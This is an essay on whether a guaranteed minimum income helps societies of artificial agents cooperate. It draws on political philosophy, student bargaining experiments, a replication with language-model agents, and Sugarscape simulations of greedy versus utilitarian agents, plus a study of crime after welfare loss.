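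In a related argument from the 1980s, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron held that people should not agree to rules they might be unable to keep, and that someone in desperate need may be unable to respect other people's property. This suggests that the minimum should be high enough to prevent desperation. De Courson and Nettle's model of desperate theft supports the same policy without any moral premise.

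### Freedom and useful work

Other defences of a guaranteed minimum don't rely on a veil of ignorance. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues for "real freedom", which means having both permission to pursue a chosen way of life and the basic resources to do so. The right to refuse a bad job is worth little to someone who would then go hungry. He therefore favours a flat payment with no requirement to work.

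Sticker (2025), in *Kant on Being a Useful Member of the World*, argues for the same policy from Immanuel Kant's ethics, which might seem to conflict with it. Kant held that people have a duty to be useful to others, but also that nobody should become a mere tool. Benefits that depend on seeking work can undermine both aims. They push people to take any paid job, even a pointless or harmful one, and make it harder to refuse an exploitative employer. Some can also discourage work by withdrawing more than a dollar of benefits for each extra dollar earned. A flat payment lets people look after relatives or do other useful work that pays little or nothing. Sticker presents this as one consideration in favour of the payment, assumes that it is affordable, and accepts that Kantians should prefer another scheme if it makes people more useful without coercing them.

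These arguments support different kinds of safety net. Van Parijs and Sticker want to pay everyone, because they object to conditions. Hare's insurance argument requires only a top-up floor or a need-based transfer. Agents could all accept "a guaranteed minimum" and still disagree about whether a rich agent should receive anything.

### Objections from property and idleness

Robert Nozick (1974) rejected every principle that requires incomes to follow a particular pattern. On this view, people who earn more through effort, talent or a fortunate birth are entitled to keep it, and taxing them to raise others' incomes violates their rights. An agent that holds this view cannot be persuaded by the veil of ignorance, because the veil hides the facts that Nozick considered decisive, such as who produced what.

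An agent with Nozick's ethics would object more to the source of the money than to the payment itself. Alaska pays its residents a small basic income from resource extraction, without taxing anyone's wages. Such an agent might accept that arrangement, unless it believed that the resources already had a rightful private owner.

Another objection is that an unconditional payment lets people who could work "live off the labour of others", as the social theorist Jon Elster put it. The usual example is someone who surfs all day. In the standard reply, which goes back to Van Parijs, two people receive the same basic income. Crazy works long hours and pays the taxes that fund it, while Lazy surfs. On this view, Crazy has no grounds for complaint, because the payment would let Crazy quit and surf too. Van Parijs also argued that good jobs are scarce assets, so people who leave them to others deserve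 a share of the jobs' value.

Sticker points out a weakness in the standard reply. If the payment would collapse once people like Crazy quit, then Crazy isn't really free to quit. Crazy may also work out of a sense of duty rather than because the life appeals. Sticker argues that Lazy acts wrongly by neglecting the duty to be useful, but that nobody may enforce this duty, so others can criticise Lazy but the state should keep paying.

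That answer lets supporters of a basic income condemn idleness, but it relies on people responding to moral criticism, which would have no effect on a greedy Sugarscape agent.

### What groups of students chose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that philosophers could not settle by introspection what a diverse group would agree on, so they ran experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Groups of five studied four principles:

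- maximise the lowest income
- maximise the average income
- maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum
- maximise the average with a limit on the gap between the richest and the poorest

In the basic version, each student first chose principles on their own in four situations like the one in the table above, then drew a slip from a bag that assigned them to an income class. They received $1 for every $10,000 on the slip. The instructions gave the odds for the first example (the shares in the table), but only the average incomes for later situations.

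The group then discussed which principle should govern a further, higher-stakes payment. Students could propose other principles, and discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average. The group had to choose unanimously by secret ballot. If it could not agree, the experimenters picked a set of incomes at random. In some later groups, pay depended on a task that the experimenters revealed only after the vote, so students could not know who would earn most. Five of these groups decided by majority.

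Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, more than three quarters chose the guaranteed minimum:

| Principle | Groups |
|---|---|
| Highest minimum (Rawls) | 1 |
| Highest average (Harsanyi) | 10 |
| Highest average above a guaranteed minimum | 63 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 7 |

Another seven groups failed to agree. All were in Poland, where the experimenters asked for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse. Every group that could talk for as long as it liked reached agreement.

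In 56 of the 76 unanimous groups, at least one student personally preferred a different principle. This is encouraging for agents with differing ethics, since it shows that people can agree on a minimum without converting each other. In their discussions, some students worried about starvation or crime, while others accepted a minimum because it still let them earn as much as they could.

Discussion changed some students' minds. Among 409 students, the number who ranked the guaranteed minimum first rose from 236 just before the discussion to 287 after the decision. When the experimenters imposed the principle without discussion, the number ranking it first did not change. But 57% of students ranked it first before they had discussed anything, so the veil of ignorance and the discussion cannot fully explain its popularity. The list of options may also have increased support for it by offering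 an obvious compromise between two extremes. The participants were all university students, though the Polish and North American samples differed considerably in their attitudes.

### How high should the minimum be?

The groups that agreed on a minimum set it between $2,000 and $24,000 a year, and more than half chose between $10,000 and $14,000. Averages at the three North American universities ranged from about $10,300 to $11,300, while the Polish average was about $19,700.

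Members' values had little influence on which principle a group chose but strongly influenced the level of the minimum. Attitudes to redistribution explained 44% of the variation in level, and attitudes and location together explained 57%. Frohlich and Oppenheimer interpret the level as the result of bargaining between people who give different weight to need, entitlement and incentives. Rawls's objection was therefore a good one, since a group can agree on a guaranteed minimum while its level still depends on the members' older disagreements.

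The level of a guaranteed minimum can matter more than the principle of having one. In the table of four societies, a minimum of $2,000 selects society 1, as would having no minimum, and none of the four can meet a minimum of $24,000. In the earlier survival example, where safe cooperation required a payment of 1 unit, agents that agreed on a minimum of 0.5 would behave as before.

### When people learn who pays

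An agreement made behind the veil of ignorance has to hold once people learn who pays and who receives. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested this by having students earn money correcting spelling mistakes. After each of three rounds, the experimenters taxed students who had earned more than the minimum and topped up the earnings of the rest.

Out of 105 students, 68 ranked the guaranteed minimum first before the work began and 66 did so at the end. Taxpayers were no less satisfied than recipients. But the experimenters calculated and collected the taxes themselves, so nobody could evade them. The students' continued approval of the rule is weaker evidence than voluntary payment would have been.

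Students did control how hard they worked, and consent seemed to affect their effort. In groups that had chosen their own rule, net recipients raised their average from 3.7 corrections in the first round to 5.4 in the last. Where the experimenters had imposed a minimum of $9,900, recipients' average went from 3.2 to 3.1. Taxpayers worked about equally hard under both arrangements.

Individual agreement mattered too. Students who personally favoured the rule they worked under improved from 5.4 corrections to 6.9, while those who preferred another rule fell from 5.2 to 5.0. The experimenters could not assign preferences at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that in a mixed population, an agent can go along with a unanimous vote and then contribute less than agents that favoured the rule.

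In a pilot session, one very productive student stopped working after seeing that another had not corrected any errors. After about a minute, it became clear that the other student was trying hard but was bad at the task, and the productive student went back to work at full speed. Five people in a room can check each other's effort this way, but a car on a public road usually cannot detect whether another car needs help or is exploiting the system.

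Designers of artificial agents also know much more than the students did. A manufacturer whose cars rarely need help has little reason to choose rules as if it might have built the worst car on the road. Manufacturers would be behind something like a veil of ignorance only if they agreed on the rules before they knew how their cars would perform.

### What language-model agents chose

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic experiment with AI agents built on large language models, and compared 33 groups of agents with 34 of the original human groups. Prompts told the agents to act like college students, gave them a limited memory and updated an imaginary bank balance. The agents ranked the four principles, practised choosing among them alone, took turns to speak for a limited number of rounds, and voted by secret ballot.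 Unlike the students, they could not propose new principles.

The main runs used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Further runs replaced these with three Chinese models (from the DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen families) or three American ones (gpt-oss-120B and two versions of Grok). Others varied the language of the prompts. The table gives the number of groups that made each choice:

| Groups | Guaranteed minimum | Highest minimum | Other principle | No agreement |
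|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| AI agents, main runs | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| American models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| English prompts | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin prompts | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish prompts | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

In the main runs, 88% of AI groups chose the guaranteed minimum, compared with 68% of human groups. Deck and colleagues conclude that the agents favoured the same principle as people but were more uniform. Part of that difference probably arises because the original experimenters made seven Polish groups stop at their first impasse. These match the seven human groups that reached no agreement. Among groups that reached agreement, 97% of AI groups and 85% of human groups chose the guaranteed minimum, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few groups.

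The choice of model made a bigger difference. Chinese models chose Rawls's principle in 14 of 33 groups, compared with only one of the 81 student groups. Language also mattered. With Spanish prompts, only half the groups chose the guaranteed minimum and 15 of 34 reached no agreement. Deck and colleagues did not establish why. All nine models date from 2025, and later ones may choose differently.

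It would be a mistake to treat the 29 groups as 29 separate votes for a guaranteed minimum. Their agents ran on three models from one company, trained on much of the same text. That text probably included many discussions of Rawls and may have included the original experiment, so some agents could have been repeating a known result. A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If the answers of any two groups have a correlation of *r*, then *n* groups provide as much information as

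$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 33 groups and a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, that comes to about two.

Having no class, race or income of their own does not make models neutral judges either. Neuman considers whether a model trained on many human perspectives might offer a "view from everywhere", but warns that training text over-represents wealthy, educated and English-speaking people. Developers then train models further to give answers that raters approve of. A model might recommend a guaranteed minimum because it applies a principle consistently, because it averages the opinions in its training text, or because raters rewarded answers that sounded fair.

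Neuman proposes tests to separate these explanations. One would describe invented groups, such as "Orins" and "Belans", with set incomes and risks, and then attach familiar labels to the same facts. If the model's choice changed, it would be reacting to the labels. Another would compare models before and after the further training to see which stage of training produced the preference.

Even a consistent preference would not show how agents behave when they have to give something up to cooperate. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), each of twelve models either cooperated far more than people typically do in the prisoner's dilemma or did not cooperate at all.

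## Did a basic income do as well as ethical conduct in simulation?

Milkowski and colleagues paid a basic income to societies of greedy agents in the Sugarscape simulation and compared them with societies whose agents followed a utilitarian rule and received no basic income. With a small payment, the greedy societies survived as often as the utilitarian ones and grew larger. With a large payment, they died out at least as often as greedy societies that received nothing.

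### How Sugarscape works

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced Sugarscape in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies* to study how social patterns arise from simple individual rules. The world is a grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that walks off the west side reappears in the east. Each cell can hold one agent and a limited amount of sugar and spice, which grow back after an agent gathers them.

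An agent's metabolism is the amount of each resource it must consume at every step. Its vision is the number of cells it can see to the north, south, east and west. It dies when it can't meet its metabolism or reaches its maximum age. Agents can trade sugar for spice, lend to each other and have children. Two agents can have a child only if both are fertile and each holds at least as much sugar and spice as it started life with. They pass some of it on to the child, so a reserve of food helps a society grow as well as survive.

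Experimenters can switch many of these features on or off. In *Replacing Sugarscape*, Kremer-Herman and Gupta built the version that Milkowski and colleagues used, and had to fill gaps in the original description. For instance, Kehoe (2015) notes in *The Specification of Sugarscape* that the 1996 rules never state when in a step agents consume their food. How such gaps are filled may affect results. Epstein and Axtell reported that trade and lending let the land support 10% to 25% more agents, while Kremer-Herman and Gupta found only about 3% more.

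### One agent's turn

Agents take turns in a random order that changes at every step. Suppose an agent needs 2 sugar and 3 spice per step and holds 5 sugar and 4 spice. With a basic income of 1 unit of each, its turn might go like this:

1. It receives the payment and now holds 6 sugar and 5 spice.
2. It eats, which leaves 4 sugar and 2 spice.
3. It looks around and sees two empty cells, one with 3 sugar and 1 spice and the other with 1 sugar and 2 spice. A greedy agent adds the two resources together, so it prefers the first cell, even though it is short of spice.
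4. It moves to that cell and takes everything, which brings it to 7 sugar and 3 spice.
5. It swaps 1 sugar for 1 spice with a neighbour and ends with 6 sugar and 4 spice.
6. If it is ill, it infects its neighbours. It may also lend or have a child.

It could also have attacked an agent from another tribe if that had been the most profitable move.

Without the payment, this agent would have chosen the same cell and ended its turn with 5 sugar and 3 spice. The agent receives the payment wherever it goes, so the payment adds the same amount to every option, just as a flat payment does in the prisoner's dilemma. But the extra units may get the agent through a run of poor harvests or give it enough to have a child.

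### How a utilitarian agent chooses

The utilitarian rule comes from *Blueprints for Machine Ethics* (Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson, 2024), which turns a method by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham into an algorithm. Bentham judged an action by the pleasure and pain it would bring to everyone it affected. A utilitarian agent picks the move that would bring the most total happiness, giving its own happiness the same weight as any other agent's.

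It estimates the happiness *h* that a move would bring to each agent as

$$h = cp\,\big[\,e(i+d) + \gamma\,e_f(i_f+d_f)\,\big]$$

Here *i* is the intensity of the effect, *d* its duration and *e* its extent, which accounts for other agents. The terms marked *f* describe later effects in the same way, which covers Bentham's question of whether a pleasure would lead to more pleasure or to pain. Later effects count for half as much (*γ* = 0.5) because they are harder to predict. The factors *c* and *p* reduce the total if the effect is uncertain or delayed.

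In this example, *c*, *p* and both extents are 1. A rich cell offers an agent an immediate intensity of 3 and duration of 2, and a later intensity and duration of 1 each, so *h* is 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If taking that cell would deprive a hungry neighbour of 8, the total is 6 − 8 = −2. A poorer cell that is worth 3 to the agent and takes nothing from the neighbour has a total of 3. A utilitarian agent takes the poorer cell, while an egoist using the same formula takes the rich one.

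"Ethical conduct" in this comparison means one simple form of utilitarianism, in which happiness means gains in sugar and spice. Utilitarian agents therefore pursue the same goods as greedy ones but also count what others gain and lose. A doomed agent's unhappiness counts against an action, but its neighbours' gains may outweigh it, and some agents give up their own lives for others.

Kremer-Herman and colleagues first compared the rules without any basic income, using 500 random starting positions. Greedy societies went through what the team calls a "murderous period", in which agents killed each other for scarce food, and more than half of these societies died out. Utilitarian societies recovered quickly and reached more than three times the average population. Extending the runs from 5,000 steps to 50,000 barely changed the survival figures, which suggests that 5,000 steps is enough to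 tell which societies will last without a basic income.

### Small payments and large ones

In the basic-income study, Milkowski and colleagues placed 250 agents at random on a 50-by-50 grid. Each run lasted 5,000 steps or until all the agents died. Agents had a maximum age between 60 and 100 steps, so a full run covered about 50 generations. Their metabolisms ranged from 1 to 4 for each resource. The agents could trade, lend, reproduce and fight, and each society began with 50 diseases.

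Greedy agents received 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10 units of both sugar and spice at every step. Utilitarian agents received no payment. Each kind of society faced the same 200 starting positions, known as seeds:

| Society | Payment of each resource | Died out | Survived without growing | Grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 2 | 0 | 198 |
| Greedy | 0 | 69 | 0 | 131 |
| Greedy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 197 |
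| Greedy | 2 | 10 | 2 | 188 |
| Greedy | 3 | 56 | 5 | 139 |
| Greedy | 4 | 78 | 9 | 113 |
| Greedy | 10 | 83 | 8 | 109 |

A payment of 1 cut extinctions from 69 to 2, the same number as among utilitarian societies. Because the simulation gives the same result from the same seed and settings, Milkowski and colleagues attribute any difference between matching runs to the payment. Luck can't plausibly explain 67 fewer extinctions in 200 runs, though it could explain a difference for a single seed, since one extra unit of sugar can change who meets whom and everything that follows. When Kremer-Herman and Milkowski repeated the comparison, 71 greedy societies died out without a payment and 4 with a payment of 1, while every utilitarian society survived.

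The benefit largely disappeared at a payment of 3. It is less clear that the largest payments were worse for survival than no payment. If the runs were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 69 and 83 extinctions about one time in seven.

Population also peaked at a payment of 1 unit, where greedy societies were about five times as large as unpaid greedy ones. Utilitarian societies were nearly three times as large as the unpaid greedy ones. Greedy societies that received 10 units were still larger on average than unpaid ones, but smaller than utilitarian societies.

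The best-performing payments also led to nearly six times as much trade as no payment, mostly because the population was larger. If there were five times as many agents, each traded only about 1.2 times as often. At a payment of 10, total trade was as low as with no payment, probably because agents had little need to trade.

Without a payment, agents died at an average age of 42. With a payment of 1 or 2, they lived almost twice as long, slightly longer than utilitarian agents. With a payment of 10, they died at an average age of 30.

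Milkowski and colleagues also calculated how long agents could last if they gathered nothing more. Unpaid greedy agents could last about 10 steps, while those paid 1 or 2 could last roughly half a lifetime. Some of this improvement arises because the measure counts future payments. An agent that holds 20 units of each resource and needs 2 of each per step can last 10 steps without a payment. With a payment of 1, the same stores last 20 steps.

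### Were the paid agents happier?

The study measured each agent's happiness by adding its scores, from −1 to 1, for conflict, family, health, friends and wealth. The maximum total was 4, because no agent gained happiness from killing. At the end of the runs, average happiness was 2.15 in utilitarian societies, 1.97 in greedy societies with a basic income of 1 and 1.33 in greedy societies with none.

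These averages include extinct societies, which Milkowski and colleagues counted as zero for the rest of the run. This greatly affected the health scores, in which a healthy agent scores 1 and a sick one −1. Unpaid greedy societies averaged 0.66, but only 131 of the 200 (0.655) survived, so the survivors must have been almost free of disease.

Dividing each happiness score by the share of societies that survived removes the zeros:

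| Society | Payment | Reported happiness | Happiness among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1.33 | 2.03 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Greedy | 2 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Greedy | 3 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| Greedy | 4 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Greedy | 10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

By this calculation, greedy agents in surviving societies were about as happy without a payment as with a payment of 1. The payment raised average happiness by preventing extinctions. The comparison is imperfect because the societies that survived without a payment probably had easier starts. A fairer test would use only the seeds in which societies survived both with and without the payment.

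The same correction reduces some of the other gains. Among surviving societies, those with a payment of 1 were about 3.3 times as large as greedy ones without a payment, rather than five times, and utilitarian ones were about twice as large. If the lifespan figures also include zeros, the average age at death in surviving societies without a payment was about 64, not 42. In that case, a small payment still lengthened lives, but by much less than the headline figure.

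The correction also affects the study's finding on inequality. An agent's wealth score depends on whether it is richer or poorer than average, so giving everyone the same amount can't make all agents feel richer. Average wealth scores were −0.26 with a payment of 1, −0.20 with a payment of 2 and −0.16 with none. Milkowski and colleagues attribute the lower scores under small payments to wider inequality, but they don't report a separate measure of inequality. Without the zeros, the scores become −0.26, −0.21 and −0.24, so they provide little evidence that small payments widened inequality. The utilitarian score was −0.10 with or without the correction, so wealth caused much less unhappiness when agents considered each other.

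### Why larger payments did harm

Milkowski and colleagues blame disease. An infected agent may need more food, be unable to see as far or become infertile. After it moves, it passes a random disease to each neighbour. In a society without payments, sick agents tend to die early, often during the murderous period. A large payment covers their extra food needs, so they live long enough to infect many others. At a payment of 10, about 75% of agents carried at least one disease.

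In the original rules that Kehoe describes, an agent needs 1 extra sugar and 1 extra spice per step for each disease to which it isn't immune. An agent that normally needs 2 of each can't live on a payment of 1 even when healthy, but a payment of 4 would support it with two diseases, and a payment of 10 with eight.

Having several diseases also makes recovery harder. Sugarscape represents each disease as a string of 0s and 1s, and an agent is immune if that string appears in its longer immunity string. An agent with the immunity string 10110 is immune to disease 011 but not to 111. If its immune system changes the second digit, the string becomes 11110, which protects against 111 but no longer against 011. An agent with many diseases can therefore lose one immunity while gaining another. Few children are born in a society like this, and they soon fall ill.

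The payment of 1 did not keep sick agents alive for long. Milkowski and colleagues compare the payment to "compassionate, palliative care", but some of its success depended on carriers dying before they could spread their diseases. A society that cared about its sick members might not want to copy that effect.

The size of the payment also determined how many agents had to gather food. If each metabolism is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, a payment of 1 meets all the needs of one healthy agent in sixteen, a payment of 2 a quarter of them, a payment of 3 just over half, and a payment of 4 all of them. Children inherit their metabolisms, so these shares would change over the generations. But extinctions rose most sharply between payments of 2 and 3, where the payment began to meet all the needs of most agents.

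### Is the harm specific to Sugarscape's disease rules?

Every run in the study included disease. The software can switch it off, but neither Milkowski and colleagues nor Kremer-Herman and Milkowski report a basic-income run without it. The Digital Terraria Lab, which publishes this research, lists no later basic-income study among its latest publications. The finding that small payments beat large ones may therefore depend on how disease works in this model.

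The extinctions give some support to the disease explanation. With a payment of 4, no healthy agent could starve, because nobody's normal metabolism was above 4. Yet 78 societies died out, which leaves disease, killing and a lack of births as possible causes. Sugarscape's diseases can also destroy a society on their own. When Kremer-Herman and Gupta tested the disease rules on 20 additional societies without a basic income, starting with ten diseases, two died out from sickness.

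The results for unequal payments are harder to explain. Milkowski and colleagues report that societies that received 3 sugar and no spice had similar results to those that received 3 of each. The sugar-only societies did worse than those that received 2 of each, even though their agents got fewer free units per step (3 rather than 4). A sick agent needs spice as well as sugar, so free sugar would keep it alive only if it could find spice or trade for it. Either trade kept many sick agents alive, or something other than disease contributed to the harm. The paper gives no figures for these runs, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

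Running the same 200 seeds without disease would directly test whether large payments do harm through contagion. If societies with payments of 4 and 10 then flourished, contagion would be the cause, and designers of other systems would need to worry about such harm only where problems can spread. For example, a faulty program with guaranteed processor time could keep sending bad data to others. If the societies still died out, large payments would have a more general problem, such as encouraging crowding or conflict.

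Even if disease is to blame, quarantine is another possible remedy besides a smaller payment. Milkowski and colleagues suggest that future agents could quarantine themselves when sick, which brings them no economic benefit. A generous payment might make this easier, because an agent with a guaranteed supply of food can stay put without going hungry. But greedy agents would have no reason to quarantine, so this remedy would need some of the ethical conduct that the payment was supposed to replace.

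### What the payment replaced

The paid agents used the same greedy rule as the unpaid ones, and their societies improved because more of them lived and had children. This fits game theory's prediction that a flat payment would improve survival without making greedy agents more willing to give anything up. The theory also predicted that larger payments would have little further effect on agents' choices, and the study provides no evidence against that. The theory did not consider that larger payments might change which agents survived to infect the others.

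The payments also added food that the utilitarian societies never received. If metabolisms average 2.5 for each resource, a typical agent needs 5 units per step, and a payment of 1 unit of each resource leaves it only 3 to gather. The same land could then feed about 1.7 times as many agents, even if no agent changed its behaviour. A society of 2,000 agents would receive 4,000 extra units at every step. None of these units were taken from other agents, whereas the basic income in *The biased interaction game* (2026) comes from a tax on the agents.

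Utilitarian agents had to make better use of what the land produced. They did in this model, but that doesn't happen in every simulation of this kind. *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons* (2026) examines a model of ancient settlements in Aksum, also built on Sugarscape's framework. Cooperation there raised the peak population from about 2,400 to 3,200. But contributing became more burdensome as the population grew, so fewer agents did it, and the population fell back to about 2,100, the same as without cooperation. An unconditional payment supplied from outside the society doesn't depend on agents continuing to contribute.

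A fairer comparison would include utilitarian societies that also received a payment. Neither basic-income study reports such a society, so their results don't show whether a safety net and ethical conduct work better together. Utilitarian agents might use the extra food to protect more of their neighbours, or might keep more carriers of disease alive.

The study also didn't test the mixed population that motivated it, because every agent in a given run followed the same rule. Milkowski and colleagues describe universal greed as the worst case, and it is a demanding test of whether a society can survive. But it doesn't show whether altruists would benefit as much as the greedy agents around them, or whether the payment would mainly help exploiters. Kremer-Herman and colleagues mixed egoists with utilitarians, but without a basic income.

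### From sugar to tokens for cars

Milkowski and colleagues also recommend a small surplus for systems outside Sugarscape, such as their proposed token allowance for self-driving cars, and warn that too much could cause stagnation or instability. The comparison is loose, because the sugar payments worked by keeping agents alive and helping them have children. Cars don't starve or reproduce, so a token allowance would have to work differently. The sugar payments also created more food, but if the tokens bought right of way, they couldn't create more of it, since letting one car through a junction makes another wait. If the junction sold priority to the highest bidder, doubling every car's allowance would let them all bid twice as much for the same gap in the traffic.

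Tokens could still share out priority more fairly. Suppose two cars each receive one token a day and must use a token to get priority at a busy junction. If an aggressive car uses its token in the morning, it has to give way in the evening to a more cautious car that saved its own. The aggressive car is no more considerate than before, but it can't push ahead every time. Tokens limit what a greedy agent can take, whereas the Sugarscape payment only gave agents more, so the simulations provide little direct evidence about whether tokens would work on a road.

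## Does a safety net still work when agents can gain by attacking one another?

In the first Sugarscape study of basic income, a small payment saved most greedy societies from extinction, even though their agents could still kill each other. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski then gave agents more victims to choose from and more to gain from each killing. In the most violent setting, about three quarters of the societies that received the payment died out, while every society of utilitarian agents survived without one. Studies of real welfare and aid programmes are more encouraging, because they show that support often reduces crime and political violence, though it can also provoke attacks by armed groups that want to steal it or stop it.

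### How agents fight

In Sugarscape, an agent attacks by moving onto a cell occupied by a poorer agent from a different tribe. When choosing a move, it compares such cells with the others it could move to. Wealth is all the sugar and spice an agent holds. The richer agent always wins, so an attacker never loses. The attacker gets whatever is growing on the cell plus some of the victim's stores. The "combat loot" setting caps how much of those stores it can take, and the rest disappears.

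Suppose a greedy agent with 12 units can either move to an empty cell that holds 4 units or kill a neighbour that has 9 units and stands on a cell that holds 2. If the loot cap is 2, both moves bring 4 units. If the cap is 3, killing brings 5, so the agent attacks, and 6 of the victim's 9 units are lost to everyone.

An agent's tribe depends on a string of 0s and 1s that stands for cultural tastes, such as religion or music. When an agent moves next to others, it flips a random digit in each neighbour's string, and a neighbour with enough matching digits joins the newcomer's tribe. Agents may attack poorer agents from other tribes, so conversion protects an agent from its new tribe but exposes it to its old one. All tribes start out the same size, so about two thirds of the other agents are foreigners when there are three tribes, and about three quarters when there are four.

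### More tribes and more loot

Kremer-Herman and Milkowski tried three and four tribes, each with loot caps of 2 and 3. They used 200 starting positions for each setting and otherwise kept the main features of the earlier study. Some greedy societies received 1 sugar and 1 spice per agent at every step and others received nothing. The utilitarian societies never received a payment. The table shows how many of the 200 societies died out:

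| Tribes | Loot cap | Greedy, no payment | Greedy, payment of 1 | Utilitarian, no payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

The payment prevented more extinctions with four tribes (78) than with three (67), but more societies were in danger, so more still died out. Raising the loot cap did far more damage. With a cap of 3, the payment prevented only 40 of 157 extinctions among three-tribe societies and 26 of 177 among four-tribe societies. This fits simple game theory, which predicts that a guarantee helps less when agents can take more from their victims.

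Kremer-Herman and Milkowski go too far in concluding that safety nets such as a basic income are not helpful when agents are prone to conflict. Even in the most violent setting, chance would produce a gap of 26 extinctions less than one time in a thousand if the runs were independent. The results do show that the payment cannot substitute for ethical conduct in that setting.

They tested only one size of payment. In the earlier study, a payment of 2 led to more extinctions than a payment of 1, but nobody has reported whether this also happens when killing is more profitable. The pair also found that when they raised the loot cap or the number of tribes further, only the utilitarian societies had any success.

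Most of the other results come from the setting with four tribes and a loot cap of 2, where many greedy societies survived. Paid greedy societies had the largest average population, even with the 25 extinct ones counted as zero. Their agents were happier than unpaid greedy agents but less happy than utilitarian ones.

Average lifespan was about 8% shorter in the paid societies than in the utilitarian ones. Extinct societies may account for the whole gap, because they made up 12.5% of the total and count as zero in the average. Agents in the surviving paid societies may therefore have lived at least as long as utilitarian agents. The main drawback of relying on the payment was the risk that a society would collapse early.

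### Why the killing continued

Most combat deaths came early in each run, when hungry agents from different tribes were scattered across the grid. With four tribes and a loot cap of 2, nearly 17% of the population died in combat at each of the first 25 steps in greedy societies. If that rate had held for all 25 steps, only about 2 of the original 250 agents would have survived, so 17% is probably the peak rate. The payment had little effect on these deaths. In utilitarian societies, combat killed about half as large a share of the population.

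Combat in the greedy societies eased after 50 steps and had almost stopped by step 500. Often this was because one tribe had exterminated the others and had nobody left to attack. In other runs, too few agents remained for attackers to find victims. Combat rose slightly in utilitarian societies partway through this period because more of their tribes were still alive.

The payment did not reduce the killing because, like any flat payment, it adds the same amount to every option. In the example with a loot cap of 3, killing still brings 1 unit more than moving to the empty cell. The payment does not protect the victim either. With 2 extra units each, the attacker has 14 and the victim 11, so the attacker still wins.

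A greedy Sugarscape agent attacks whenever that is its most profitable move, even if it has plenty of food, whereas the thieves in De Courson and Nettle's model steal out of desperation.

The payment may make some agents more attractive targets, though this is an inference that Kremer-Herman and Milkowski did not test. It adds sugar and spice to an agent's stores, which a killer can take. If loot is capped at 3 units, giving 2 units to an agent that has 1 raises what a killer can take from 1 unit to 3, until the agent eats. Giving the same amount to an agent that has 9 doesn't increase the loot, because it already exceeds the cap. Any added danger would therefore fall on the poorest agents, who need the payment most. The payment also keeps more agents alive, which leaves more potential victims within reach in later steps.

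A utilitarian agent counts what the victim loses. In the example, killing would gain the attacker 1 extra unit, but the victim would lose its life and 9 units of stores, so the agent would normally choose the empty cell. It can still attack if doing so would produce more total happiness, so combat did not disappear from the utilitarian societies.

### Limits of the combat model

Because wealth decides every fight, attackers face no risk. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski acknowledge that real conflicts are less predictable and that their rule may favour agents born rich or with good vision and a low metabolism. Raising the loot cap and the number of tribes did not noticeably change how much of the killing the rich did compared with the poor. But if attackers could lose, some might decide a small gain wasn't worth the danger, especially if a guaranteed income already kept them alive.

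Sugarscape has no police or government either. A killer keeps what it gains and faces no punishment. Victims also have nowhere safe to store their food.

The comparison with utilitarian societies is limited in a different way, because every agent in them followed the same utilitarian rule and none had to deal with a greedy neighbour. They achieved their perfect survival record with a shared ethic, which the basic income was supposed to make unnecessary. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski plan to find out how many greedy infiltrators a cooperative system can withstand, and to try other ethics, such as Aristotle's.

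### Crime after people lose support

People who steal usually risk punishment, and many of them need the money. A guaranteed income might therefore reduce crime among people even though it did not reduce killing among greedy Sugarscape agents. In *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, Deshpande and Mueller-Smith (2022) studied the reverse case, in which young people lost an income they had relied on.

They studied Supplemental Security Income (SSI), an American programme that pays cash to people with disabilities and low incomes. In August 1996, Congress required the programme to reassess recipients at age 18 under stricter adult rules. Almost nobody who turned 18 just before the law took effect had a review, while nearly 90% of those who turned 18 afterwards did. Since the two groups differed by only a few months in age, later differences between them probably came from the reviews.

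Turning 18 after the cutoff raised the chance of losing SSI by 36 percentage points. It also raised the average number of criminal charges over the next two decades from 2.04 to 2.21. If only the people who lost SSI changed their behaviour, the extra 0.17 charges came from about 36% of the group. Dividing 0.17 by 0.36 gives just under half an extra charge for each person removed. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith used the same method to estimate the other effects of removal:

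| Outcome, ages 18 to 38 | Without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges per person | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| Chance of incarceration in a given year | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| The same, men only | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| The same, women only | 0.7% | 2.4% |

Charges for crimes that bring in money, such as theft, burglary, fraud, drug dealing and prostitution, rose by 60%, while other charges rose by only 10%. This suggests that people were replacing lost income, which averaged nearly $10,000 a year for those who would otherwise have stayed on SSI. Some found legal work instead, but removal from SSI raised the chance of steady work at minimum-wage levels by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for the chance of a charge for an income-generating crime.

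The government spent most of what it saved by removing people from benefits on dealing with the resulting crime. Over two decades, each removal saved it $49,100 in benefits, health care and extra tax revenue, but cost it $41,000 in policing, courts and prisons. The crime also cost victims $85,600 per removal, by a conservative estimate.

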